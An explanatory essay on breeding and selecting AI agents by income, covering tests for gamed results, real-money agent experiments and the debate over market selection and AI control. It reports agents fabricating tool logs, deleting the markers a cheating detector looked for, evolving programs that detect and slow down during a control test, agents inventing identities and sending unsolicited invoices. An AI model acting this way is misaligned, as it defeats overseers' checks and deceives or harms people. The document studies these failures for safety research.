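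Upkeep should work best in a middle range. It has to be higher than what the agents an operator wants to remove can earn, and lower than what the rest can earn. The operator can estimate both figures by running the population for a while without removing any agents. The range rises as the population improves. Once every agent earns about 8 units a round, an upkeep of 7 removes only the unlucky ones, so the operator has to either raise it to favour better agents or stop replacing agents.

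## Testing whether the survivors are capable or have gamed the rule

Once every agent in a population earns more than its upkeep, the balances no longer help an operator judge the work. An agent that earns 8 units a round by answering well ends up with the same balance as one that earns 8 units by fooling the grader. A tester can first repeat the run without selection, give the survivors fresh tasks, and score them under a different payment rule. The tester can then find out what produces their income by removing inherited parts one at a time, tracing lineages, reading the inherited prompts or code, and accounting for every payment.

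### Repeat the run with random survival

The first check is a neutral run, like the one in which the arithmetic agents became more accurate without any payments. If agents improve as much in it as they do under selection, selection probably did not cause the improvement. Ideally, the neutral run removes as many agents in each round as the selected run did, so that the runs differ only in which agents are removed.

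The tester should count runs, not agents, because agents in one run share ancestors. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore treated each run as one data point. If selection has no effect and the tester compares three selected runs with three neutral ones, there is a one in ten chance that every run in one group will outscore every run in the other. With four runs of each kind, the chance is about one in 35.

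Some conditions labelled "neutral" are not neutral runs. In the contract-bidding experiment by Ying and colleagues, the "Neutral" agents received no advice about honesty but still rewrote their instructions in response to winning or losing.

A neutral run can't separate skill from gaming, because a trick that pays well also spreads faster than chance would allow.

### Give the survivors fresh tasks

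For the next check, the tester stops all removal and copying and gives the survivors questions they have not seen. Qi and colleagues tested Economy of Minds this way, using a separate copy of the population for each question so that one question could not affect another. Agents that normally see their balances should also see them during the test. Otherwise, they may behave differently because nothing seems to be at stake.

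Testing on new questions may not expose a trick that works on every question of the same kind. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts of evolving programs that surprised the people running them. In one, neural networks had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some high-scoring networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could score well by eating every other object. These networks would have scored just as well on new objects in the same alternating order. Randomising the order solved the problem. The editors chose the accounts from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence of what can happen but not of how often it does.

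The test also needs enough questions. An agent that gets 10 of 20 questions right could plausibly have a true success rate from 27 to 73 per cent. A tester needs nearly 400 questions for each version of the population to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real improvement from 50 to 60 per cent.

Moving agents to a new setting is a harder test than giving them new questions of a similar kind. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes coding agents that rewrite their own code. The system chooses parents largely by benchmark score, so the agents don't have to earn a scarce resource. Their success rate on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The improvements also helped when the researchers replaced the underlying language model, and agents that had evolved only on Python tasks got better at Rust, C++ and Go. A trick specific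 to one benchmark would be unlikely to transfer so widely.

Testers can also measure gaming itself on fresh tasks. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) describes agents selected by a numerical grade and then tested on a type of programming that the grade did not cover. The original agent gamed 55 per cent of 38 test cases. A descendant gamed 39 per cent, the same as a version designed by people, and a later descendant gamed 32 per cent. So selection on a grade can be followed by less gaming on other tasks, although the last two figures differ by only three cases and the study does not identify which changes were responsible.

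### When the test decides which agents survive

Charles Ofria, one of the researchers in the Avida study of logic functions, used a test that also removed agents when he was studying how self-copying programs cope with high mutation rates. Programs could copy themselves faster by performing tasks, and he wanted to block such improvements so he could study resistance to harmful mutations separately.

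Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused and measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment. It deleted any mutant faster than its parent and kept the rest. This should have stopped copying speeds from rising, and at first it did, but later they began to climb again.

The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they appeared not to replicate and passed the test. In the main population they copied themselves faster than before. Any mutant that happened to stop in response to those inputs survived, and its descendants inherited the response, so the programs didn't need to understand that this was a test.

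Ofria then gave the test the same random mix of inputs as the main environment. This helped, but copying speeds still rose. The programs now only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up copying. A program that performed them half the time had a 50 per cent chance of passing the test, and could then copy itself faster. Because the system tested only new mutants, the program faced the risk once but its lineage benefited from faster copying in every generation. A lineage that loses half its members at the test but then grows 10 per cent faster per generation than its rivals makes up the loss in eight generations.

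The method that finally worked tracked replication rates along each lineage and removed, in real time, any program that would have out-replicated its ancestors. Programs could no longer avoid removal by slowing down during a separate test, because the system now measured how fast they copied themselves in the population itself.

If a test decides which agents survive, selection favours whatever passes it, including behaviour that appears only during the test. To learn what the agents can really do, an operator therefore needs at least one other test that doesn't affect which agents are removed or copied.

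Even that test becomes less reliable if the operator uses it to choose between populations. Suppose ten populations can each answer half of all questions correctly. On a test of 20 questions, the best of the ten will score about 67 per cent on average, purely by luck. The operator needs another set of questions to find out how good the chosen population is.

### Change the payment rule

A tester can also score the survivors by a different measure of the same task. In one case that Lehman and colleagues collected, researchers used an evolutionary program called GenProg to repair faulty sorting software. Their tests checked only whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg made the software return an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. A second test that required every input number to appear in the output would have caught this.

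Two rules can share a flaw, however. Peter Krcah bred simulated creatures to jump, and at first rewarded the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most were about 15 centimetres tall and jumped about 7 centimetres, but some were tall towers that never moved. He then rewarded the height reached by whichever block had started closest to the ground, which a motionless tower cannot raise. Some creatures then evolved into long poles with heavy tops. They fell head first and swung their feet into the air, scoring nearly ten times as high as before without jumping. Such a creature would also do well under the original rule, because its centre of gravity starts high up. Measuring how far the centre of gravity rose from its starting point would have exposed both designs.

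A lower score under a new rule doesn't prove gaming, since the new rule may be harder. Testing the founders under both rules helps separate these explanations. Suppose the founders score 40 and the survivors 80 under the old rule. If the founders score 30 and the survivors 65 under the new one, most of the improvement is probably real. If both score 30, the improvement depended on the old rule.

The tester should repeat this check as the run continues. The appendix to *SpecBench* (2026) reports an earlier study in which coding agents repeatedly revised programs to make them faster or better. The share of runs that had improved the score without improving performance on the real task was 26.4 per cent after 10 steps and 57.8 per cent after 100. The agents in that study were not competing to survive, but gaming could also become more common over time in a population that is.

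### Remove inherited parts one at a time

To adapt Avida's knock-out tests to language models, a tester can delete one sentence from an inherited prompt and run the agent on the same questions again. The tester should measure the quality of the work separately from income, because the combination of the two is informative:

| After removing the part | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Income and quality both fall | The part helps with the intended task |
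| Income falls but quality does not | The part exploits the payment rule |
| Quality falls but income does not | The part supports a quality that earns nothing |
| Neither falls | The part does nothing, or another part does the same job |

The last result is common when a prompt contains redundant instructions. If a prompt includes one instruction not to explain and another to stay silent, deleting either one alone may change nothing, so the tester also has to delete both together.

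Parts that look irrelevant need testing as well. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a reconfigurable chip to distinguish two signal frequencies, and after 5,000 generations it worked perfectly. When he disabled the elements that were not connected to the main circuit, it performed worse, apparently because the design relied on electromagnetic effects between elements with no wired connection. The circuit also depended on that particular chip and on the laboratory's temperature. An agent's skill may likewise depend on the model or software around it, and removing parts of its prompt would not reveal this.

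### Trace lineages and read what they pass on

A family tree helps show when a change appeared and whether the agents that inherited it prospered. Qi and colleagues tracked the balances of individual agents that designed computations for an AI chip and earned money when their work produced a new record. In one run, a planning agent had two successful offspring. In another run, both descendants of an agent that summarised earlier attempts went bankrupt. But records are usually easier to break early on, so an early lineage can earn more than a later one without being more skilled. Offspring also inherit the rest of the parent's prompt along with a useful change, and a family tree can't separate the effects of the two.

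Reading the prompts or code can reveal how an agent earns its score. Zhang and colleagues found falsification this way. When the record of its work grew very long, the model behind their coding agents sometimes wrote an imaginary command and its result as plain text instead of running the command. In one log, it wrote that six tests had passed, although it had run none. *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, an account by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the project, adds that the fake log later misled the agent into treating its changes as having passed.

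The researchers ran a separate experiment to breed agents without this fault. The software added markers to the log whenever an agent really used a tool, so the same markers in the model's own text showed that it had imitated a tool call. On each of three programming tasks, an agent could earn up to 1 point for avoiding such imitations and up to 2 if it also used tools in every call to the model. Its final score was the average across the three tasks.

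Over 150 rounds, one agent scored 1.67 out of 2.0 without cheating. Its lineage had improved the logging and tried methods such as deleting invented tool calls from the text. Another agent scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its lineage. It had removed the code that wrote the markers the detector looked for, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone, so the detector found nothing. The agents couldn't see the detector's code while modifying themselves. Zhang and colleagues say the agents cheated more often when they could see it.

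Sakana AI credits the discovery to the system's record of every code change. The change looked harmless because a comment described it as replacing text markers with a "structured format". A reviewer had to know that the score depended on those markers to recognise the problem. The same system had produced coding skills that transferred to new models and languages, so a good result under one scoring rule doesn't show that agents evolved under another are capable.

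Sometimes a suspicious result turns out to be sound. For a signal-routing problem, Babak Hodjat's system evolved a solution that seemed to have too few rules to work. His team expected to find a bug, but the solution gave the right answer in every possible case. It needed fewer rules because it relied on the order in which the software evaluated them, so it might fail in software that used a different order.

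### Account for the income

A full account starts with the population's total balance. Over any period,

change in total balance = outside payments + new agents' opening balances − charges − balances removed with agents

If the two sides don't match, money is entering or leaving through a route the operator has missed. The operator also needs to separate each agent's payments for accepted work from gifts, payments by other agents and what remains of its opening balance. This would identify agents that survive on their starting money or on money from other agents.

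Another program-repair case shows why the account should record what each payment was for. Researchers scored programs by how closely their output matched correct answers stored in files. After several generations, many programs suddenly had perfect scores. One program had deleted the answer files, and the test then gave full marks to that program and all its peers. In a population paid by score, unrelated lineages would all have started receiving full payment at once. Inspecting their code would not have explained why, because most of them had done nothing to cause it. A record of each payment and the answer it was based on would have shown that the files were missing.

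Charges need the same scrutiny. When researchers limited the processor time that programs could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever, because sleeping didn't count as use. If agents were charged only for computing, one that slept forever would never go bankrupt, even though it earned nothing. Charging agents for existing as well would eventually remove it.

Even a complete account can't show that a customer paid for good work, so the operator also needs a measure of quality that doesn't depend on the customer's opinion. In Diagon, Liu and colleagues hid each task's benchmark score from the buyer, which let them compare what buyers paid with how good the work was.

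### Which experiments ran which checks

| Experiment | Checks on the result | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Code read; programs compared head to head | Skill at a task, because it set none |
| Avida's logic functions | Parts removed; lineage traced; different functions left unrewarded | Skill beyond the rewarded functions |
| Hayek | Larger puzzles; rules of the economy changed | Whether trained agents could solve other kinds of puzzle |
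| Economy of Minds | Fresh questions with selection off; parts of the economy removed; lineages traced; prompts read | How much selection added to prompt rewriting; whether scientific answers satisfy another grader |
| Arithmetic markets | Neutral run; new sums every round; lineages traced; prompts read | Whether accurate agents do well on other problems |
| Diagon | Quality measured separately from payment; comparison with agents working alone | Whether replacing the poorest agents improves the work |
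| Contract bidding | Claims compared with private profiles; strategies tried in new scenarios | Whether deception would spread through selection |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Other models and programming languages; lineages traced; code read | Whether choosing parents by score beats choosing them at random |

Avida has the best-supported claim of capability, partly because its task has exact answers. Among the populations of language models that could go bankrupt, Economy of Minds has better evidence of skill on unseen questions, while the arithmetic markets have better evidence that selection caused the change. Neither experiment tested its evolved agents under a different payment rule. Part of this gap would be easy to fill for the arithmetic markets, since anyone could try the published prompts on word problems or longer sums without repeating the evolution.

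## Making agents earn money in the real economy

An operator who runs a simulated market can raise the pay until good agents cover their upkeep. In the real economy, customers set the pay and computing companies set the running costs. In 2026, several groups tried making agents earn real money by giving them wallets or bank accounts. A few agents made sales, but hardly any earned close to their running costs, so how long they lasted depended little on how well they earned.

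### Income has to be within reach

If an agent spends more than it earns, its money lasts for

days to bankruptcy = opening balance ÷ (daily spending − daily income)

Suppose two agents start with $600 each. One spends $10 a day, earns nothing and lasts 60 days. The other spends $20 a day and finds customers who pay it $2 a day, so it lasts 33 days. The only agent with any skill at earning goes bankrupt first. If the operator then copies the survivor, agents that spend less will spread, and an agent spends least by doing nothing.

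Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, call an agent self-funding when, over a period such as a week,

expected revenue ≥ model calls + tools + servers and storage + transaction fees + failed attempts

Selection for earning requires only some agents to pass this test, or to come close enough that their income makes a real difference to how long they last. Qu and colleagues say there is little evidence so far that agents can support themselves for long. They cite a report of an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly 10 cents a post. They don't give the cost of producing each post, so it's unclear whether the agent made a profit.

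A crypto wallet lets an agent pay bills without waiting for a person's approval, but the agent still needs customers, and whoever runs its server can still switch it off. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) calls it a misconception that owning a wallet makes an agent autonomous.

### OpenLife

In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) released six agents onto the internet with memory, tools and no assigned task, starting with an agent called sami in late March 2026. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT 5.4 and one on Gemma 4 26B, hosted on local hardware. Each model call reduced the agent's budget, and an agent with no budget left would count as dead.

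No agent earned enough to keep going before the opening balance of $600 ran out. From 9 May the researchers kept the agents alive with an allowance of $15 a day. In mid-June, about twelve weeks into the experiment, a stranger paid $5 for a book of essays that sami had compiled and put on sale. This was the first money an agent had earned outside a task the researchers had assigned, and it was equal to eight hours of the allowance.

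Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to their own software, which was not yet good enough at sustained, self-directed work, and partly to the internet, which gives agents almost no way to earn. Websites require phone numbers, use puzzles to keep software out and are designed on the assumption that every account belongs to a person. The researchers think they reduced the software's shortcomings as they improved it, but the barriers to earning online remained. They also found that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solutions would help it survive.

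The researchers describe the project as a proof of concept rather than a controlled experiment. People created accounts for the agents, repaired failures and made changes the agents asked for. The researchers also kept adding tools and processes during the run. In the first few days, for example, the system woke sami every five minutes, and dozens of wake-ups a night at a few cents each used up most of its daily budget. The researchers then lengthened the interval, which probably saved more money within a couple of weeks than the first book sale brought in.

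The most important change was to the agents' instructions. Those supplied by the platform underneath OpenLife said that agents had no independent goals and should not pursue "self-preservation, replication, resource acquisition, or power-seeking". In late April the researchers deleted that passage and told the agents they were artificial life, living in the real world. Unprompted activity then rose steeply. Masumori and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of the new wording from anything that emerged by itself. The agents could also come across the project's description of them online, and several discussed it.

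### Two sets of accounts

The figures on sami's blog, samiopenlife, differ from the paper's. In *79 Days, $2,370 Spent, $50 Earned*, the agent reports spending $2,370 on a budget of $30 a day and earning $50 once, for building a software bot in its second week. By the paper's figures, sami would have used only about $1,100 by the time of that post, counting the opening $600 and a month of allowance.

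The blog's spending total doesn't look metered. It is exactly 79 times $30, yet sami had already given the same total four days earlier, in *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, so the researchers' figures are the safer guide to costs.

The two accounts of income may both be right. The paper's $5 excludes tasks assigned by the researchers, so it would leave out the $50 if that job came through them. In *Day 6*, sami says it has joined Their Inc., a company Masumori also belongs to. The payer isn't named in the paper or the blog, so this explanation is a guess.

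Sales continued after the paper, and by mid-August sami had sold eleven books for a total of $55, according to *What It's Like When the Fourth Volume Sells*. Masumori had set up the files, the payment processing and the shop. In *What It's Like When the Third One Sells* (2026), sami reports that three of the first six sales were to one person, who bought each of the first three volumes, so some of the income may be closer to patronage than to ordinary trade. Even with the $50 job included, sami's known earnings by mid-August would pay for one week at $15 a day.

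The paper reports that no agent earned enough to support itself and that the allowance kept all of them running. The sales sami made later were far too small to replace that allowance. Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* repeats a conflicting claim from social media that five of the agents ran out of money and died while sami survived by working as a freelancer, but it warns readers that the claim comes from a single thread.

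### Two agents told to earn or die

OpenLife's agents had months to find work, and nobody ordered them to make money. In 2026, for *Asking agents to make money to survive*, Paras Chopra instead told agents to make money "by any means necessary", offered a million more tokens for every $100 they deposited, and said they would die if their tokens ran out.

Letting such an agent interact with real people would have been irresponsible, so Chopra used GPT 5.6 Terra to simulate the internet. When an agent searched the web, sent an email or ran a command, the simulator wrote a plausible response consistent with its earlier ones. One agent started with 10,000 tokens and the other with a million.

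The agent with the small budget kept calculating what it could still do with its remaining tokens. It combined several actions into one step to save tokens and gave up on jobs that would take too long. It also kept reminding itself to stay lawful, and refused to bypass sites' checks on who was using them. It had earned nothing when it stopped with 418 tokens left.

The agent with the large budget explored more widely. It opened an account on a site that pays tips for small jobs and submitted five transcriptions of images, hoping to earn $10. When another site asked for its real identity, it made up a name, date of birth, address, phone number and education. It also applied for a $120 spreadsheet job by claiming experience it didn't have. None of its work had earned anything by the time it reached Chopra's limit of 50 turns, which ended the run before it came close to dying.

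Two runs can't establish that a bigger budget makes agents less honest. If the budget made no difference and every agent had a 50% chance of inventing an identity, then in a quarter of such pairs only the agent with the larger budget would invent one. The agent with the larger budget also had time to reach more forms with questions about its identity, so it had more opportunities to lie.

Both agents decided within a few turns that they were in a simulation. Telling another agent that the world was real made it more suspicious. Chopra suspects that safety training may lead models to this conclusion, because an unsafe action seems acceptable if nothing is real. But the cautious agent believed the same thing and stayed honest, so the belief can't fully explain the other agent's behavior.

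The runs show that an agent under this instruction can fabricate an identity without anyone suggesting it, but not how often that happens. They also don't show whether either agent could have earned money on the real internet, since the simulator decided which sites paid. Chopra copied neither agent, so selection can't explain the difference between them.

### Real businesses with real bank accounts

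For *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs gave each of seven agents, all running on different models, $300, a computer, a bank account and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours, the agents had spent about $360 of their money and about $2,800 of the company's on computing. Their only revenue was $5 that the agent running on Grok 4.5 had paid itself.

That agent collected about 780 email addresses from job seekers and repeatedly sent them offers to rewrite their CVs. The agent running on Qwen 3.8 sold reviews of software projects. When email services began to block its messages, it switched to the payment company Stripe, which emails customers whenever it issues an invoice. The agent sent 50 invoices totalling $12,350 to strangers who hadn't ordered anything. Bottleneck Labs stopped the run after people complained, and cancelled the invoices.

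Nobody paid, but the largest invoice was for $599, more than the roughly $400 that computing cost per agent. If one careless recipient had paid, the Qwen agent could have looked like the best business in the group. When honest work earns nothing, a dishonest method needs to succeed only once to stand out, and an operator who copied the richest agent would copy that method too.

Giving an agent an existing product didn't solve the problem either. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent took over a live phone app for 24 hours. Users rose from 61 to 66, cash fell from $350 to $250.50, and the app brought in no new revenue.

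A test with stricter rules produced some real sales. In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, released in December 2026, three models each set up five businesses with $1,000 apiece. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. The results below are from Faisal (2026), *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. The last column is a projection that assumes each model kept losing money at the same rate.

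| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business | Days until $1,000 runs out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 | 16 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 | 13 |

All 15 businesses lost money, even though the figures leave out the cost of running the models. Astra came first because it spent little on advertising. It also turned customers away because it read a rule about delivery within 24 hours too strictly. Fable made nearly all the sales, but its businesses would have gone bankrupt in less than half the time Astra's would have taken.

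Among single businesses, Andon Labs lists one that made no sales and lost $18, and another that sold funeral programmes to two customers and lost $503. An operator who removed the business with the larger loss would keep the one with no customers. Three days is a short trial, and the funeral business might have found cheaper ways to advertise, but under a bankruptcy rule it would have had only about three more days to do so.

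The models also differed in honesty, with no clear link to money. Neon twice entered a false birth date on sign-up forms, whereas Fable refused to enter one. Copying the agents with the highest balances would have favoured Astra over both.

The same kinds of model do much better when customers are already there. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives a model a simulated vending machine to run for a year. GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that sold nothing in the real test, finished with $15,515 on average, and the fifth-placed model finished with about $9,000. Customers were also already there when Anthropic let a version of Claude run a real vending business for its staff. The staff talked it into selling at a loss, but Blockworks' *The theory and practice of AI companies* reports that the small business eventually became profitable after a second AI agent began setting it sales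 targets.

An operator who wants to select for skill at earning could start with a business like that one, where a competent agent can already make a profit. Harder tasks, such as finding customers for a new product, could come later. Avida similarly rewarded programs for simple logic functions before they could perform hard ones.

### Agents that pay their own bills

Many hobbyists have given a single agent a little money and told it to cover its costs. The best-documented case is in Manifund's *Can an AI agent pay for itself?*, an application for research funding. In August 2026 the applicant gave an agent 21.5 USDC, a digital currency worth one dollar per unit. A month later it had 22.61, a gain of $1.11. Its server cost about $10 a day, or roughly $300 over the month. The applicant says costs were 125 times earnings, but the ratio from these figures is about 270. The applicant paid for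 the server separately, and if the agent had paid for it from its own wallet, it would have run out of money in about two days.

The agent seemed to do adequate work. It made 50 submissions for bounties, which are prizes people offer for completing a task, and none were rejected. It came first twice, once against 128 people. All its income came from these bounties, and it never made a sale.

The operator then counted the potential buyers on x402, a system that lets software pay for online services. On 21 August it had 15,155 listings and had handled about $32,000 in 30 days. One gift-card service accounted for 68 per cent of that. The remaining listings averaged about 68 cents a month, and the median was 2 cents. Another marketplace had 290 agents offering services but had never recorded a contract. The operator was asking for $8,000 to continue the count, which may have given it a reason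 to shade the results, but the wallet is public and a poor result is hard to advertise.

*AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups* (2026), from build or die, a company that hosts self-funding agents, is more optimistic. It says that "many" agents on the company's platform earn money. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, and its own figures suggest that the amounts are tiny. Three agents appear in both its spending table and its list of paid services. Together they spent $18.79 in 37 days and took in 71 cents, from 71 paid calls at 1 cent each.

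On that platform an agent stops working when its deposit runs out and dies 24 hours later unless its owner adds money. The company doesn't say how many have died. If owners rescue the agents they like, survival depends on what appeals to owners as well as on what customers pay.

Other projects have also been lax about shutting agents down when their money runs out. dutchaiagency's *We started as four AI agents with $100. Now we're two* (2026) describes agents that shared a wallet and were supposed to stop when it was empty. They had earned nothing and spent 1 USDC. On 4 May, somebody moved the remaining 113.89 USDC to another address, leaving less than a tenth of a cent, but the agents kept running. Two of the original four had already left while the wallet was nearly full, so a lack of money can't have been the reason. *12 Days as an Autonomous AI Agent* (kai-agent-free, 2026) describes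 another agent that started with about $10 and reported no revenue.

The main counterexample is an operator's own account, Indie Hackers' *I gave my AI agent $50*, which describes an agent called Earendel that tried to earn enough to buy its own computer by selling collections of prompts. It had made just over $25 by its fifth day and $880 within a week of launch, from 26 paid sales. Four buyers paid between $50 and $150 each, when the previous highest payment was $20, which suggests some people were paying to support the experiment. If so, the next agent to try this may earn much less because the idea will no longer be new.

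Crowding also reduces what agents can earn. In *I'm an AI with $25 and a mission*, from Elif's Newsletter, an agent reports that software bounties of $50 to $100 attract 10 to 25 competing entries, mostly from other AI agents. If 25 equally good agents compete for $100, each earns $4 on average, so an agent that spends $5 on its entry can expect to lose money. Copying a successful agent makes this worse, because the copies compete with the original for the same bounties.

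### Whether any of these populations has evolved

In the published accounts, the agents varied and some earned more than others, but nobody replaced failed agents with altered copies of successful ones. This means none of the accounts describes selection in the strict sense. The six OpenLife agents also differed in their underlying models, so we can't learn much from their histories about which inherited instructions help an agent earn.

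A project called Automaton comes closest, in its design, to making an agent earn money to survive. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails* (Christopher, 2026) describes it as an agent that checks its wallet, cuts its spending when money is low and stops when there is none. Its creator says it also replicates without human help. As of February 2026, it was unclear whether the marketplace meant to sell it computing power worked at any meaningful scale. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objected to the whole idea, saying that it lengthens the feedback loop between humans and AI.

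A copy of a successful agent may not earn as much as the original. Part of sami's income came from a reader who followed its story, and a copy with the same instructions would have no such reader. Accounts, reputation and novelty raise an agent's earnings but don't necessarily pass to its offspring. In terms of the breeder's equation, the heritability of income could be close to zero even if some agents make a lot of money.

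Selection also depends on who owns the wallet. Qu and colleagues suggest that copies of an agent could keep their own earnings, share one wallet, or keep their own earnings and pay part of any surplus to the developer. With a shared wallet, profitable agents support unprofitable ones and they all go bankrupt together, so bankruptcy can't select the more profitable agents. Separate wallets avoid this, as long as the owner doesn't top them up.

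An operator could also subsidise earnings until agents improve. Sami's book sales came to about 92 cents a day. Adding $16 to every dollar earned would just cover an upkeep of $15 a day, and an agent that sold nothing would still go bankrupt. But an agent that bought its own book for $5 would receive an extra $80. The Grok agent paid itself $5 even when it had nothing to gain, so the operator would have to check where every payment came from before adding to it.

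## Selection that no one designed: markets, users and evolving AI

Customers do something like selective breeding when they cancel one AI service and sign up for another. The service that gains customers runs more copies of its model, its developer has more money to train a successor, and competitors imitate whatever seems to have worked. Biologists, philosophers and economists disagree about whether this is natural selection and, if so, whether it will make AI systems harder to control.

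The Price equation helps to show where researchers who worry about market selection differ from their critics. Suppose two models each handle half of all conversations, and one is honest 90 per cent of the time and the other 70 per cent. Average honesty is 80 per cent. If customers find the less honest model more pleasant and its share rises to 60 per cent, the average falls to 78 per cent. If both developers then retrain their models to be five points more honest, the average rises to 83 per cent. Selection by customers lowered average honesty by two points, and redesign raised it by five. The worried researchers expect competition to push redesign in the same harmful direction as customers' choices, while their critics expect developers to keep correcting the problem.

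### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, made the best-known case for worrying. The argument that Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, put forward runs roughly as follows:

1. AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions. There are many of them, they differ in how well they spread, and developers keep and copy features of the successful ones.
2. Competition among companies and militaries decides which ones spread. An organisation that replaces people with AI and supervises it less can get ahead of a more careful rival.
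3. Natural selection usually favours selfish traits. Altruism evolves mainly where it helps relatives or where others return the favour, and neither condition is likely to hold between people and AI systems far more capable than they are.
4. The most successful AI agents will therefore tend to deceive others and gain power. If they are also more intelligent than people, humanity could lose control of its future.

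This argument is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to want the outcome. Each company may prefer a slower, safer race but still cut back on supervision because its competitors have. Software also copies itself far faster than animals reproduce, so selection could do in months what takes thousands of years in nature. Hendrycks doesn't think the outcome is inevitable, and recommends designing agents' motivations carefully, limiting what they can do and building institutions that reward cooperation.

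*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls an AI "selfish" if it helps people build more intelligent systems that happen to be harder to interpret, because this reduces human control even if the AI has no motive to reduce it. Such a broad definition makes the third step easier to accept but the fourth harder, since a system that people can't interpret won't necessarily resist them.

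### Selection for tameness

The philosophers Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), accept that AI systems can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows, because the conditions don't specify who does the selecting. Dogs meet all three conditions because they vary in temperament, inherit it and leave different numbers of puppies. But people killed aggressive dogs or refused to breed from them, so many breeds became docile. Hendrycks sets aside the difference between natural and artificial selection because it matters little to biological theory. Boudry and Friederich reply that it matters a great deal for predicting which traits will spread.

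A population is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it has escaped that control. By this test today's AI is domesticated, because people decide which models to train, release and retire. OpenAI developed GPT-5, for example; it did not evolve from altered copies of GPT-4 competing in the wild. AI development also differs from ordinary evolution because designers make large, deliberate changes and borrow freely from their competitors, so separate lineages are hard to trace.

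Boudry and Friederich reject only the claim that competition alone will make AI selfish. They agree with Hendrycks that AI systems reproducing without supervision and competing for computing time or money would be a grave danger. They also don't claim that domesticated AI is safe. An army could breed ever more lethal systems while controlling every copy.

One objection is that an AI could pretend to be docile to avoid being weeded out. One reply is that an AI with that aim must already be selfish, so the objection assumes what it sets out to prove. Natural selection could produce that selfishness only if each generation were slightly more selfish than the last and the designers didn't notice and select against it. Those who make this reply know of no compelling reason to expect this.

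*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from biology. Organisms must constantly obtain resources or die, so evolution has given them a drive to preserve themselves, whereas language models take their goals from users' prompts. This account is reasonable for a chatbot that somebody else pays for, but it is less reassuring for agents that must earn their upkeep, because their designers have deliberately made them obtain resources to survive, as organisms do.

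### The exchange in PNAS

In *Evolvable AI*, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and control erodes. They argue that current research is moving from breeder towards ecosystem scenarios, where even very simple systems produce cheats and parasites, as Tierra did.

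Breeding AI may not go as well as breeding cattle, for several reasons. Farmers select for traits such as milk yield, which don't help a cow escape. AI developers select for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control animals. Control also has to be nearly perfect because, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* explains, any imperfect attempt to limit reproduction selects most strongly for whatever evades it, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. AI also has many breeders with different aims. A developer may select for docility, but a social media platform can then select for engagement and a criminal for the ability to evade filters.

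Boudry replied in PNAS, and at greater length on his blog. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he points out that programmers have bred chess programs for strength for decades without making them harder to control. He adds that having many breeders is normal, since thousands of farmers and dog owners shaped domestic species without a central plan. He argues that AI breeders' different tastes should make it less likely that all AI systems converge on one selfish type, and that if a criminal breeds a harmful AI, the harm comes from the criminal's aims.

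He also doubts that language models really deceive. He argues that they have learned from human writing, so they produce deceptive text where a story would call for it, and developers then retrain them to stop. He expects some AI systems to go feral eventually and thinks they would be hard to eradicate. But he compares them to computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without a truly catastrophic result.

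In July, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in *Reply to Boudry* that breeders of complex AI can judge it only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. For example, a model that fails disastrously once in 10,000 tasks will get through a 1,000-task test without such a failure about nine times out of ten, yet it will fail about 100 times in a million tasks. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without an explicit request, or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They concede that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say it could let uncontrolled evolution begin. They consider the stakes high enough to want regulation before the danger is obvious.

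Boudry responds in *What Does AI Want?* that breeders have always judged by visible traits, because for most of history they knew nothing about genes. He also argues that a deployed model gains nothing by deceiving anyone, because its future propagation doesn't depend on whether the deception works. He is wary of the precautionary principle because delaying a useful technology can also do harm, but he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how close the danger is.

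### When the breeder can't see the trait

Boudry's claim about propagation is weakest in markets where buyers prefer invented claims, because anyone who copies the richest sellers there also copies their deception. A model's future then depends on how well it deceives, even if it has no awareness of this and no desires.

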